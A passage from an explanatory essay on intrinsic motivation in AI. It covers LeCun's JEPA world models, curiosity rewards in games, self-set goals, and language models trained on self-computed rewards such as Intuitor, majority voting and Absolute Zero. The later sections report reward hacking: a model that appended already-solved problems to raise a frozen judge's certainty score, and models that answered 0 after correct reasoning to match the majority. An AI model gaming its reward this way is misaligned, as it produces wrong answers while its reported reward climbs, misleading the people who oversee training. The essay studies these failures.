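The negative sign means that a faster push would lower the cost. The robot can keep adjusting the speed until it reaches 2, without touching the box. A learner that doesn't know the formula has to push the box at 1, receive a score of −9, fetch the box, push it at 1.1, receive −7.29, and infer from the difference that faster is better. This is only a nuisance when there is a single speed to choose, but it could take a huge number of trials with dozens of joints to move over hundreds of steps.

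LeCun is responding to *Reward is enough*, a 2021 position paper by Silver and colleagues. He argues that a reward, being a single number, gives a learner little information, whereas a world model can learn from everything the sensors pick up. The agent would learn mostly from prediction, and reward would play "a relatively minor role" in its learning. But the cost would still determine which predicted future the agent pursued, as it does for the parcel robot.

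Whether the agent can use the formula also matters more than where the formula is located. As Barto pointed out, a circuit inside a robot's casing can supply a reward, but a learner that receives only the circuit's output still has to find out by trial and error what raises it. An agent could, however, plan with a formula that somebody sent it over the internet. LeCun accepts that some reinforcement-learning systems already use world models, or critics that approximate the reward, so his approach overlaps with reinforcement learning.

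The advantage also depends on an accurate world model. If the floor is more slippery than the robot's model predicts, so that the box travels 4a metres, the calculated speed of 2 will send it to 8 metres.

### A world model that leaves out details

LeCun considers designing and training world models the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades. Part of the difficulty is that nobody can predict every detail of the world. If a machine watching a video of a car approaching a fork in the road tried to predict every pixel of the next few seconds, it would have to predict how each leaf moves.

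His answer is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. One encoder turns the video before the fork, x, into a representation sₓ, a list of numbers that might capture the car's position and speed. Another turns the video after the fork, y, into s_y. The model predicts the second list from the first and ignores the leaves. A further variable, z, stands for what x doesn't reveal, such as whether the car will turn left or right. The model's error is the distance D between the actual and predicted representations:

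E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(sₓ, z))

If the encoders produced the same list for every video, this error would be zero but the predictions would be useless. Researchers call this failure "collapse". To prevent it, LeCun wants training to keep as much information as possible in both representations while making one predictable from the other. Training must also limit the information in z, because z could otherwise contain the representation being predicted.

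Even so, there may be too many possible futures to examine. If z has two possible values at each step, 20 steps produce more than a million possible sequences. The agent would have to concentrate on the likely ones. It could choose a plan with a low average cost, or one that also avoids large variations in cost.

LeCun would stack several of these models into a hierarchical JEPA, or H-JEPA, in which higher levels predict further ahead in less detail. A driver can predict roughly when she'll arrive at work without foreseeing every turn of the wheel. To plan a commute, the top level might set "reach the station" and "catch the train" as conditions for the level below to satisfy. The lower level would treat each condition as a cost and look for actions that reduce it, and so on down to individual movements.

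This is how the design would generate goals. Nobody would need to tell the machine to walk to the front door, because that subgoal follows from the goal of getting to the station. The top-level cost, however, still comes from the built-in drives and the task the configurator has selected.

### Systems A, B and M

In a March 2026 paper, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik focus more on how a machine could manage its own learning. They call learning from observation "System A" and learning from action "System B". A toddler can learn about a new toy by watching another child play with it (System A) or by banging it on the floor to see what happens (System B).

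System A can learn from large amounts of data, but it can't choose what to observe next, and it has difficulty distinguishing causes from correlations. System B can test causes by acting, but it needs many trials. Dupoux and colleagues want each to help the other. System A would give System B compact descriptions of the world, predictions, and signals such as surprise that encourage exploration. System B would collect better data for System A by moving around and handling things.

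Today, engineers decide when a machine learns in each way. The developers of a large language model, for example, first train it to predict text and then apply reinforcement learning based on human feedback. Dupoux and colleagues would give this job to a third component, System M (for "meta-control"). They write its policy as π(aᵐ | sᵐ), where sᵐ is a summary of the machine's internal condition and aᵐ is a change in how its parts work together.

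The summary would include three kinds of signal:

- signals about the machine's own knowledge, such as prediction error or uncertainty
- built-in alarms for important situations, such as a steep drop or somebody's direct gaze
- signals from the body, such as low energy or damage

In response, System M could switch a component between learning and acting, give it a target or an internal reward, or replay old experiences to it. During something like sleep, System M might disconnect the motors and cameras while the world model learns from memory.

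Like the configurator, System M directs the other components, but the configurator's most important job is to set subgoals, while System M mostly controls how and when the machine learns. In 2022, LeCun wanted to fix the drives that determine what the machine counts as good or bad, whereas Dupoux and colleagues propose to hard-wire System M's rules about when to explore, plan and act. They stress that the objectives of living organisms change with age and circumstances. They concede that fixed rules for learning "may seem a bit extreme", since people pick up new ways of learning at school, but reply that a fixed System M could still support more advanced kinds of learning, such as learning through communication.

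Dupoux and colleagues suggest that System M's rules could come from a two-level process modelled on evolution, rather than from an engineer writing them by hand. Individual agents would learn during their "lifetimes", while an outer process adjusted System M and the starting condition of Systems A and B from one generation to the next. The rules would be fixed for each agent, like an animal's instincts. But somebody would still have to choose what the outer process selected for. Dupoux and colleagues call the proposal a "blueprint" that needs a lot more work.

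### What researchers have built

Researchers have made most progress on the world model and on planning with it. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a 1.2-billion-parameter model, on more than a million hours of video and a million images, without labels. Meta then used about 62 hours of robot data to train a version, V-JEPA 2-AC, that predicts the effects of actions. According to *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026), an article on the Italian site TuttoTech, this version completed 65 to 80 per cent of tasks that involved picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. It controlled robot arms in two laboratories where no training data had been collected. This supports LeCun's claim that a machine can learn much of what it needs by watching, although the tasks were simple and took place in controlled settings.

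Predicting representations instead of pixels also makes planning faster. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that planning with V-JEPA 2-AC takes about 16 seconds per action, while a comparable method that generates pixels takes about 4 minutes. Sixteen seconds is still far too slow for tasks that require quick reactions, such as catching a falling cup.

These planners follow the Mode-2 procedure, but with a much simpler cost. As Destrade and colleagues (2026), in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, explain, the planner minimises the distance between the representation it predicts and the representation of a goal. In the notation used above, the cost is roughly

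C = D(predicted representation, goal representation)

*VJEPA* (2026) describes a similar cost function in related work by Terver and colleagues. Someone has to supply the goal, and nothing in the function corresponds to hunger, pain or curiosity. The experiments therefore test whether a machine can plan with a learned world model, but not whether a fixed set of drives produces sensible behaviour or whether a configurator can balance those drives against a task. Destrade and colleagues call the earlier results "promising yet still limited".

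LeCun's first open question in 2022 was whether anyone could build an H-JEPA and train it from video. In October 2026, he and four colleagues presented *H-JEPA* (2026), a hierarchy of world models for planning from images. As in the 2022 design, each level predicts further ahead than the one below, and its predictions become that lower level's subgoals. *WARP-JEPA* (2026), which followed in November, addresses the time that such planning takes. Its trained networks propose whole sequences at once, and the world model is used only to pick the best. This is close to LeCun's suggestion that a learned policy could give the planner a good starting point. *WARP-JEPA* also identifies a weakness of hierarchies, which is that if a higher level sets an inaccurate subgoal, the levels below plan toward the wrong target.

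Other researchers are working on uncertainty. *VJEPA* replaces JEPA's single prediction with a range of possible futures, as LeCun wanted, but *From Generation to Simulation* notes that only theory and toy experiments support VJEPA so far.

Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku have also studied what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. In their example, described in Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026), an unknown current pushes a boat off course, and the question is where the boat would have ended up on another heading in the same current. They argue that a model that has learned only from what happened can't answer this on its own, however much data it has. Their method also uses the observed result. In the simplest case, if the boat ended up 10 metres east of its predicted position, the model could shift its prediction for the other heading 10 metres east as well.

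In four physics simulators, this raised the share of variation explained by the model's predictions from 38–46 per cent to 86–96 per cent. The work is a preprint and its results hold only under certain conditions, but it could matter for a machine that learns from its own costs because it helps to separate bad decisions from bad luck. For example, if a parcel robot met an unexpected crowd, that wouldn't necessarily mean it had chosen the wrong corridor.

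### From "autonomous" to "advanced"

LeCun has changed the name of his programme more than once. In an April 2022 talk, *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, he asked how machines could learn like animals and humans (LeCun, 2022). By June, the title had become *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs. AMI stands for "Advanced Machine Intelligence", though the initials also fit "Autonomous Machine Intelligence" from the June 2022 title.

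LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in seed funding, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, and is building on JEPA. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says it will begin with fundamental research and won't have a product within three months as an ordinary start-up might.

LeCun still argues that large language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, though one of his arguments from 2022 now looks weak. He wrote that it was "essentially impossible" to give such a model a goal dynamically. People now do this with an ordinary sentence, and *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* notes that current language models can use outside tools and complete multi-step tasks. His more recent objections, reported in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, are that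 these models aren't grounded in the physical world and have no lasting memory of their experiences. He accepts that they are becoming very good at writing code.

The company's stated aim is AI that understands the world, keeps a lasting memory, reasons, plans, and is "controllable and safe". The world model and the planning come directly from the 2022 paper, but the company doesn't mention intrinsic objectives or autonomy in this statement.

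## How can a machine learn from rewards it computes itself?

The planners that researchers have built on LeCun's ideas still need somebody to supply a goal. Researchers in reinforcement learning have gone further with curiosity by letting an agent compute part of its own reward. They usually add this part to the reward from outside:

total reward = external reward + β × internal reward

The external reward might be the score in a video game, and the internal reward might measure how surprising the last screen was. β sets how much the internal reward counts, so with β at 0.1, ten units of surprise are worth one point of score. With β at 0, the agent plays for the score alone, and the score matters less as β grows. If there is no external reward, the size of β doesn't affect which policy is best, because it multiplies everything the agent receives. Most of the agents below learn by trial and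 error, unlike LeCun's agent, which plans with its intrinsic cost.

An internal reward is most useful when external rewards are rare. If a game gives its first point only after a hundred correct moves, an agent that starts by moving at random will almost never score, so it will have almost nothing to learn from. An internal reward gives it feedback at every step. But if β is too low, the agent may never explore far enough to find the points, and if β is too high, it may keep exploring after it has found them. Designers can reduce this problem with an internal reward that shrinks as the world becomes familiar, so that the external reward gradually has more influence on the agent.

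### Surprise, progress and influence

The simplest internal reward is prediction error. The agent uses a world model to predict the next state, sees what actually happens, and receives the difference as its reward:

internal reward = ‖ s[t+1] − Pred(s[t], a[t]) ‖²

The agent earns little reward in places it already predicts well, so it moves on to places where its predictions are still poor. The assumption is that a poor prediction means there is something left to learn.

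Learning progress drops that assumption and rewards the improvement itself:

internal reward = earlier prediction error − recent prediction error

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewards of this kind in the early 1990s, and Oudeyer and Kaplan later developed them for robots. An agent rewarded for learning progress avoids both what it already knows and what it can't learn, because its error isn't falling in either case.

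The third measure, empowerment, concerns how much influence an agent has over its future. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 and defined it as

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, and S′ is the state its sensors will register afterwards. I is the mutual information between them, which is roughly how much one could learn about the action from the result. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A robot that can reach eight states has an empowerment of 3 bits, and a robot that can reach only one has 0.

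An agent that maximises empowerment seeks situations in which its actions can lead to many different outcomes. For example, it can learn to balance a pole on a moving cart without being told to, because it has more control over an upright pole than over a fallen one. The main difficulty is that calculating empowerment takes a great deal of computation when there are many actions or the agent looks far ahead.

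### A corridor, a puzzle and a random screen

Suppose that a robot can visit three places. It already knows the corridor. The puzzle is hard, but the robot can learn it. The screen shows random patterns that nobody could predict. The robot has visited each place several times and recorded its prediction error early on and again recently:

| Place | Earlier error | Recent error | Reward for prediction error | Reward for learning progress |
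|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known corridor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Learnable puzzle | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Random screen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

A robot that seeks prediction error goes to the screen and stays there. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem. The puzzle was equally rewarding at first, but became less so as the robot learned about it. A robot that seeks learning progress goes to the puzzle. If its error there later levels off at 0.1, its reward will fall to 0 and it will look for something else.

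Changing β wouldn't fix the first robot. Suppose it also earns an external reward of 0.2 each time it goes along the corridor to deliver the post. Its total reward is then 0.2 + 0.1β in the corridor, 0.5β at the puzzle and 0.8β at the screen. It delivers the post when β is below about 0.29 and watches the screen when β is higher, so it never works on the puzzle at any β. The second robot earns 0.2 in the corridor and 0.3β at the puzzle, so it delivers the post when β is below two-thirds and works on the puzzle when β is higher.

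Learning progress is harder to measure than the table suggests. If the error at the screen varies between 0.7 and 0.9 from one visit to the next, a chance drop of 0.2 will look like progress. The robot has to average over many visits to a place, and by the time it has a reliable estimate, it may have already learned most of what it can there.

With empowerment as the reward, the puzzle offers 3 bits if the robot can choose freely among eight settings, while the screen offers none because the robot can't affect its pattern. The robot would therefore prefer the puzzle, but it would stay there even after mastering it, because its influence over the puzzle doesn't shrink as the puzzle becomes familiar.

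### Curiosity in video games

The best-known experiments with curiosity date from 2017 and 2018. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) tried to keep irrelevant changes, such as moving leaves, from adding to an agent's reward. They trained one network to identify the action the agent had taken between two successive images. The network had to represent the parts of the image that the agent could affect, and it could ignore the rest. A second network predicted the next representation, and its error was the agent's internal reward.

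They tested this in a maze of rooms from the game *Doom*, where the only external reward was for reaching a particular object. In the hardest version, the agent started about 350 steps from the object. Without curiosity it never succeeded, and neither did an agent that predicted raw pixels. With the learned representation, the agent reached a perfect score in about two-thirds of training runs. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent with no external reward learned to get through more than 30 per cent of the first level.

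Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) then removed the external reward from 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, for their *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because the agent could have learned from it indirectly that dying was bad. Agents that used Pathak's kind of representation still outscored a random player in about 75 per cent of the Atari games. One reason is that dying usually returns the agent to the start, which it has already seen many times, so a curious agent has an incentive to stay alive.

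This is impressive for agents that never saw the score, but it depends partly on the games, which people design so that a player who does well sees new things. For a curious robot in an office, unfamiliar places may not be useful. Burda and colleagues also put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel. The agent then took much longer to learn its way through the maze. Pathak's representation didn't prevent this, because the picture depended on the agent's actions.

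Later in 2018, Burda, Edwards and two other colleagues proposed a different measure in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. They used a neural network with fixed random weights to convert each screen into a list of numbers, and trained a second network to reproduce the list. The second network's error was low for familiar screens and high for new ones, so they used it as the internal reward. The agent no longer had to predict what would happen next, which removed much of the noise, though an endless supply of unfamiliar pictures could still distract it.

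They tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must fetch keys and avoid traps over long stretches without scoring. The agent averaged 8,152 points with external and internal rewards combined, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without the internal reward. The usual human benchmark is 4,753. The agent occasionally completed the first level.

Other methods have since beaten these results. *Go-Explore*, by Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, averaged more than 43,000 points on the same game by storing promising states and returning to them before exploring further. Agent57, which DeepMind announced in 2020, scored above the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. It combined random network distillation with a measure of novelty within a single playthrough. It also learned how much weight to give the internal reward, so its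 designers no longer had to fix one value of β for every game.

### Agents that set their own goals

A curious agent of this kind looks for something new, but it doesn't pursue a particular goal. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) surveys agents that do. The word "autotelic" combines the "auto" of "autonomous" with the Greek *telos* (end or goal). An autotelic agent learns to represent possible goals, generates and selects some of them, and tries to achieve them.

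In their account, a goal has two parts: a description, and a function that scores whether the agent has achieved it. The agent's policy takes the description as an extra input, so that the same network can pursue many goals:

1. The agent selects a goal g, such as "the red block is on the blue block".
2. It acts according to a policy π(a | s, g), which depends on the state and the goal.
3. It uses the goal's function to score the result, and this score is its reward.
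4. It updates the policy and selects another goal.

Designers often have the agent relabel its failed attempts as successes at a different goal. If it tried to stack the red block but knocked the block to the left edge of the table, it can store the attempt as a successful example of moving the block there. This lets it learn something from almost every attempt.

Learning progress can also guide the choice of goals. Suppose a robot arm touches the red block in 95 per cent of attempts, the same as last week, while its success at stacking has risen from 20 to 45 per cent. It has never moved a third block, which is out of reach. The arm should practise stacking, because that is the only task at which it is improving. In 2019, Colas and colleagues built a simulated arm that chose goals in this way. It used the absolute size of the change in success, so it also returned to skills it was forgetting.

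The designer still has a large influence on which goals such an agent can set. If the designer defines a goal as an arrangement of blocks, the agent may invent thousands of arrangements but will never try to make a noise. Some agents can set a wider range of goals because they learn goal representations from experience or recombine descriptions that people have given them. This wider range does not settle whether the goals would be the agent's own.

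### Rewarding a language model for certainty

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on rewards that the models compute from their own outputs. Developers usually train a model to reason by giving it problems with known answers and rewarding it when it gets one right. This works well in mathematics and programming, but somebody has to supply the answers or write the tests. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced Intuitor, a method that uses the model's own certainty as the reward instead of checking its answers.

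A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each token it assigns a probability to everything in its vocabulary. Intuitor measures how far these probabilities p are from a uniform distribution U, in which every token is equally likely, and averages the result over the whole response:

self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(U ‖ p)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.25 each give a score of 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 0.43, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 2.08. The score doesn't depend on whether the favoured token is correct.

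The model writes seven responses to each problem and computes the self-certainty of each. Training then makes the responses with above-average self-certainty more likely and the others less likely. Developers use the same procedure, called GRPO, when they score responses against correct answers. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared Intuitor with GRPO, which used the correct answers, and with a version that treated the model's most common answer as correct. The table gives the percentage of problems each version solved. The first two tests cover mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests writing programs, and CRUXEval-O tests predicting a given program's output.

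| Source of the reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Model's own certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

They claim in their abstract that Intuitor "matches" GRPO in mathematics, but on this model it scored two to three points lower. It did better than GRPO on the programming tests, although the training contained no programming problems. On a 14-billion-parameter model it was also slightly ahead in mathematics, with 77.0 per cent on MATH500 against 75.8 for GRPO and 67.4 before training.

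Some of the gains may come from learning how to respond rather than from better reasoning. Before training, a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 0.2 per cent of the GSM8K problems, because it produced repetitive nonsense when given instructions in a chat format. After training, it solved 71.1 per cent. It is unlikely to have learned that much arithmetic from its own certainty, so it probably had most of the ability already.

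Like curiosity methods, Intuitor computes a reward from the agent's own predictions, but it rewards a model for being sure, whereas a curious agent seeks out what it can't yet predict. In the example with three places, a robot that sought certainty would stay in the corridor. A language model can't choose its problems the way the robot chooses where to go, because somebody else chooses them, but it can change how it answers.

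Zhao and colleagues saw signs of this themselves. When they used a frozen copy of the original model to measure certainty, the model in training learned after about 100 steps to end its answer with a second problem that it had already solved. This raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. The behaviour disappeared when they measured certainty with the model in training instead. Another reward, which penalised uncertainty more directly, led the 1.5-billion-parameter model to print the same character whatever the question was.

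### Why the gains don't last

Zhao and colleagues' main runs lasted only 58 steps, or one pass through the problems. They also ran a two-pass comparison, in which Intuitor stayed near its peak. Studies with longer training have mostly found that performance rises and then falls. The most detailed study, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), argues that these rewards mainly strengthen whatever the model already prefers.

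Their argument is easiest to follow for majority voting, where a response earns 1 if it matches the model's most common answer and 0 otherwise. Let p be the share of responses that give the most common answer. If training found the best policy for this reward, the new share would be

p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

The factor k is greater than 1, and it is larger when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weaker. Suppose that 60 per cent of the responses to a problem give 42 as the answer and k is 3. The share rises to 82 per cent, then 93, then 98. A real training step raises it by less. The model becomes more reliable if 42 is correct and consistently wrong if it isn't, and its reward rises just as fast either way. He and colleagues extend the analysis to rewards for certainty, which they say sharpen the model's preferences in a similar way.

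They tested this by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 problems, one at a time, and rewarding it for certainty. In 22 cases the model's answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. In the other three, two answers went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong.

The effect on other problems was less predictable. He and colleagues trained the model on six problems for which its most confident answer was usually wrong. Afterwards, it solved two new problems that it had got wrong before the training. They suggest that training made the model more decisive in general, which helped on problems where it was more confident in the right answer. So the training can improve a model without correcting its answers to the training problems.

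With about 17,000 problems, however, the improvement didn't last. Majority voting at first matched or beat training on correct answers, but then the model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. He and colleagues tried different settings for five kinds of internal reward, and nearly all eventually led to decline. Even the most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 steps. An earlier paper, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), found the same pattern for majority voting, with reward jumping suddenly as accuracy on new problems collapsed.

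A model rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own responses can earn full reward while giving wrong answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science problems. Asked how much sucrose a solution needed, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula. Because every response ended in 0, they all matched the majority and earned the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports the same behavior, again with correct reasoning before the zero.

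Rewards for certainty fail in other ways. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on programming problems, including self-certainty, the reward used in Intuitor. Two members of the team had also worked on Intuitor. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote long chains of reasoning. The best of the four methods reached 16.6 per cent on LiveCodeBench after 30 steps, compared with 15.4 per cent for GRPO at step 100. All four then levelled off or declined, and self-certainty fell furthest, to 9.3 per cent by step 200.

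The responses also shrank from an average of about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, while models trained with real tests still wrote about 5,300. The self-rewarded models were more confident about both correct and incorrect programs, so their confidence had become a poorer guide to which programs worked. Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite in mathematics, where Intuitor's certainty separated right answers from wrong ones better than GRPO's did. Differences in the two studies' starting models, tasks or lengths of training could explain this. *Two is better than one* (2026) also found that self-certainty alone led to stock responses of about 100 tokens.

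Researchers also disagree about whether it helps to train a model on its own certainty before training it on correct answers. In Zhao and colleagues' test, a model scored 67.2 per cent on MATH500 after one pass with Intuitor and then one with GRPO, compared with 64.4 per cent after two passes with GRPO. Jin and colleagues found no such gain in programming. A model that switched to GRPO after 50 steps of training on self-certainty scored 15.1 per cent, about the same as a model trained with GRPO from the start, and one that switched after 105 steps scored 12.0 per cent.

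The results depend heavily on the starting model too. *No Free Lunch* (2025) found that internal rewards could match or beat verified ones early in training, but did little for models already trained to follow instructions. He et al. saw a Llama model collapse within 40 steps, while one Qwen model's rewards stayed more than 80 per cent accurate throughout.

Whether the model collapses also depends on the amount of data. When He and colleagues trained for 600 steps, the model collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. Training on 32 problems improved its results on other tests even when almost all the majority answers were wrong. The researchers think that a small set changes the model only locally, whereas a large one changes its general way of answering. Internal rewards are therefore more promising for adapting a model to a few dozen problems than for training it indefinitely.

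Several groups have tried to prevent the collapse by combining signals. *Co-rewarding* compares the model's answers to a question with its answers to a rephrased version, and *Two is better than one* combines certainty with agreement between answers. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes EVOL-RL, a method that rewards novelty as well as majority agreement. This brings back something like curiosity, because a model that always gives the same response loses the reward for novelty.

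These combinations may delay collapse for a long time, but stability over one training run doesn't show that a method would remain stable indefinitely. But He and colleagues go further than their evidence when they call collapse inevitable, because most of their experiments used a single small model and their proof assumes that the majority answer never changes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is unsettled when training without labels works, and that seems right.

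### A model that invents its own problems

In the methods above, people still choose the problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write its own problems and then solve them, much as an autotelic agent sets goals and then pursues them. A program that runs Python code, rather than the model itself, judges the answers.

Each problem consists of a program, an input and the output that the program produces. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. For the first kind of problem, the proposer might write a list-reversing program and give it the input [1, 2, 3]. Python runs the program, and the output, [3, 2, 1], becomes the correct answer. The solver gets only the program and the input, and receives a reward of 1 if its prediction is right. Wrong or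 badly formatted responses receive a penalty.

The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If q is the solver's average success rate over several attempts, then

proposer's reward = 1 − q, if q is between 0 and 1

proposer's reward = 0, if q is exactly 0 or exactly 1

The proposer gets a reward of 0.75 for a problem that the solver gets right in two attempts out of eight, and nothing for one that the solver always or never gets right. The reward is highest for problems that the solver can only just solve, at 0.875 for one success in eight compared with 0.5 for four, although Zhao and colleagues say that the formula favours moderately difficult problems.

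The reward is meant to capture how much the model could learn from a problem, but it measures difficulty instead of learning progress. It can therefore reward problems that teach nothing, as with the random screen. If a program printed the result of a coin toss, the solver would guess correctly about half the time and the proposer would earn about 0.5. Zhao and colleagues guard against this by running each program twice and rejecting it if the outputs differ. A coin-toss program would pass that check half the time, so other filters would have to catch it.

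They gave the process one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged, though they say the model could have started without it. The main version began from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model already trained on a large amount of code. Its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests. Its overall average of 50.4 was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems chosen by people. That model still scored higher on mathematics, at 41.6.

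Bigger Qwen models gained more, with 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 13.2 for the 14-billion-parameter one. A Llama model gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from a method that used human-made problems. The Llama model also occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning, so they call for more work on safety.

He and colleagues class this method as one with an external reward. The Python program may run on the same computer as the model, but its result for a given answer doesn't change when the model changes. They expect such rewards to scale better, because a program that checks code stays just as reliable as the code gets more complex.

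A model can still learn to exploit a fixed judge, though, as one did with the frozen copy in the Intuitor experiment. Python works better because it checks whether the output is correct, while the frozen copy measured only how certain a response looked.

The judge may not need to be separate from the model either. He and colleagues trained models on an arithmetic puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Each model proposed a solution, then checked it in response to a second prompt. Using this check as the reward worked much better than rewarding certainty, apparently because checking a sum is easier than finding one. The models tried to exploit their own checks at around step 200, but the checks then became more accurate again and the models continued to improve. The method is less likely to help when answers are as hard for the model to check as to produce.

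### What people still supply

"Without external rewards" and "zero data" describe what these researchers removed from training. Every method still needs something from outside:

| Method | Formula | Data or environment | Checker | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity in games | The designer's measure of surprise | A game that people made | None for the internal reward | A training budget chosen by the researchers |
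| Self-set goals | The designer's rule for selecting goals | A simulator or robot, and often a fixed range of goals | A scoring function, which may be learned | A training budget chosen by the researchers |
| Intuitor | Self-certainty | A pretrained model, a prompt and 7,500 problems | None | One pass through the problems |
| Majority voting | Agreement with the most common answer | A pretrained model and a set of problems | None, only a rule for comparing answers | The researchers' choice, ideally before collapse |
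| Absolute Zero | Separate rewards for proposer and solver | A pretrained model, three types of problem and one example | Python | A number of rounds set in advance |

The pretrained model is probably the most important of these for the language-model methods. It has already learned from a huge amount of human writing, and Intuitor can only reward it for being certain about things it has some grasp of. When Zhao, Kang and colleagues tried the method on a basic Llama model that scored close to zero in mathematics, the model didn't improve. The starting model also serves as a reference during training, with a penalty for moving away from it. Without that penalty, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 8.1 per cent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 9.3 before training and 15.3 after training with the penalty.

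The stopping point is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the reward. If accuracy rises and then collapses, somebody has to stop training at the right time, and they can't use the model's own reward to decide when, since it keeps going up. In practice researchers watch the model's scores on test problems with known answers. He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse as an efficient way to predict which models will benefit from ordinary reinforcement learning. They say this requires no correct answers, but they define collapse as the point where the rewards' accuracy, measured against the correct answers, falls below 1 per cent.

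## Is an objective installed by a designer the machine's own?

People don't choose their basic drives, such as hunger and the dislike of pain, but most of us would still say that a woman looking for lunch is pursuing a goal of her own. A machine that computes its own rewards likewise uses a formula that somebody else chose. Anyone who denies that a robot looking for its charger is pursuing its own goal has to explain how it differs from the woman.

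### Evolution as a designer

Barto, Singh and Lewis point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that every reward comes from inside the animal, so this can't be what makes the woman's case different. An animal learns from reward signals that its own brain produces, and only indirectly from food or praise. A biscuit produces a strong signal in someone who is hungry and a weaker one in someone who has just eaten. Curiosity also depends on both the world and the person, because an event surprises only someone who didn't predict it.

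*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) calls the part of a learner's environment inside its body the "internal environment". All of an animal's reward signals come from there, whether it is eating or exploring.

The evidence suggests that evolution built in our drive to explore, rather than that we acquire it ourselves by learning. On an older theory, an animal explores because exploring has led to food in the past. Singh and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn such a connection. And a learned reward fades unless it keeps leading to the original reward, such as food, whereas exploration stays rewarding without any food.

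Singh and colleagues use these points to compare intrinsic with extrinsic reward and don't discuss whose goals a robot has. But the points support an argument by analogy. Evolution gave us curiosity without our consent, and we still regard it as our own. So a robot's curiosity can't be someone else's just because an outside process installed it.

This seems right, although the analogy isn't perfect, because evolution has no plans, while a designer usually wants something from the machine. Suppose a company gives a companion robot a liking for conversation so that its owner will keep paying the subscription. The liking serves the company's purpose, whereas human sociability doesn't serve anybody's purpose in that way. This is a good reason to distrust the robot, but a weaker reason to say that the liking isn't the robot's own, because a random search could have produced the same formula, and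 the robot would then work in the same way.

### A search for reward functions

Singh and colleagues also studied what sort of reward function evolution would favour. They looked for the function r* that gives

r* = the r that maximises E[ F(h) ]

Here h is the whole life of an agent that learns from the reward function r in a randomly chosen environment, F(h) scores that life for "fitness", and E is the average over environments and lives. There is an inner search, in which the agent learns during its life how to collect reward, and an outer search across many lives for the reward function that leads to the most fitness. They ran the outer search by trying a large number of reward functions and comparing the scores, without simulating generations of breeding.

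In the first experiment, an agent lived on a six-by-six grid with two boxes in the corners. Each closed box contained food, but the food escaped one step after the agent opened the box, so the agent had to eat at once. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life.

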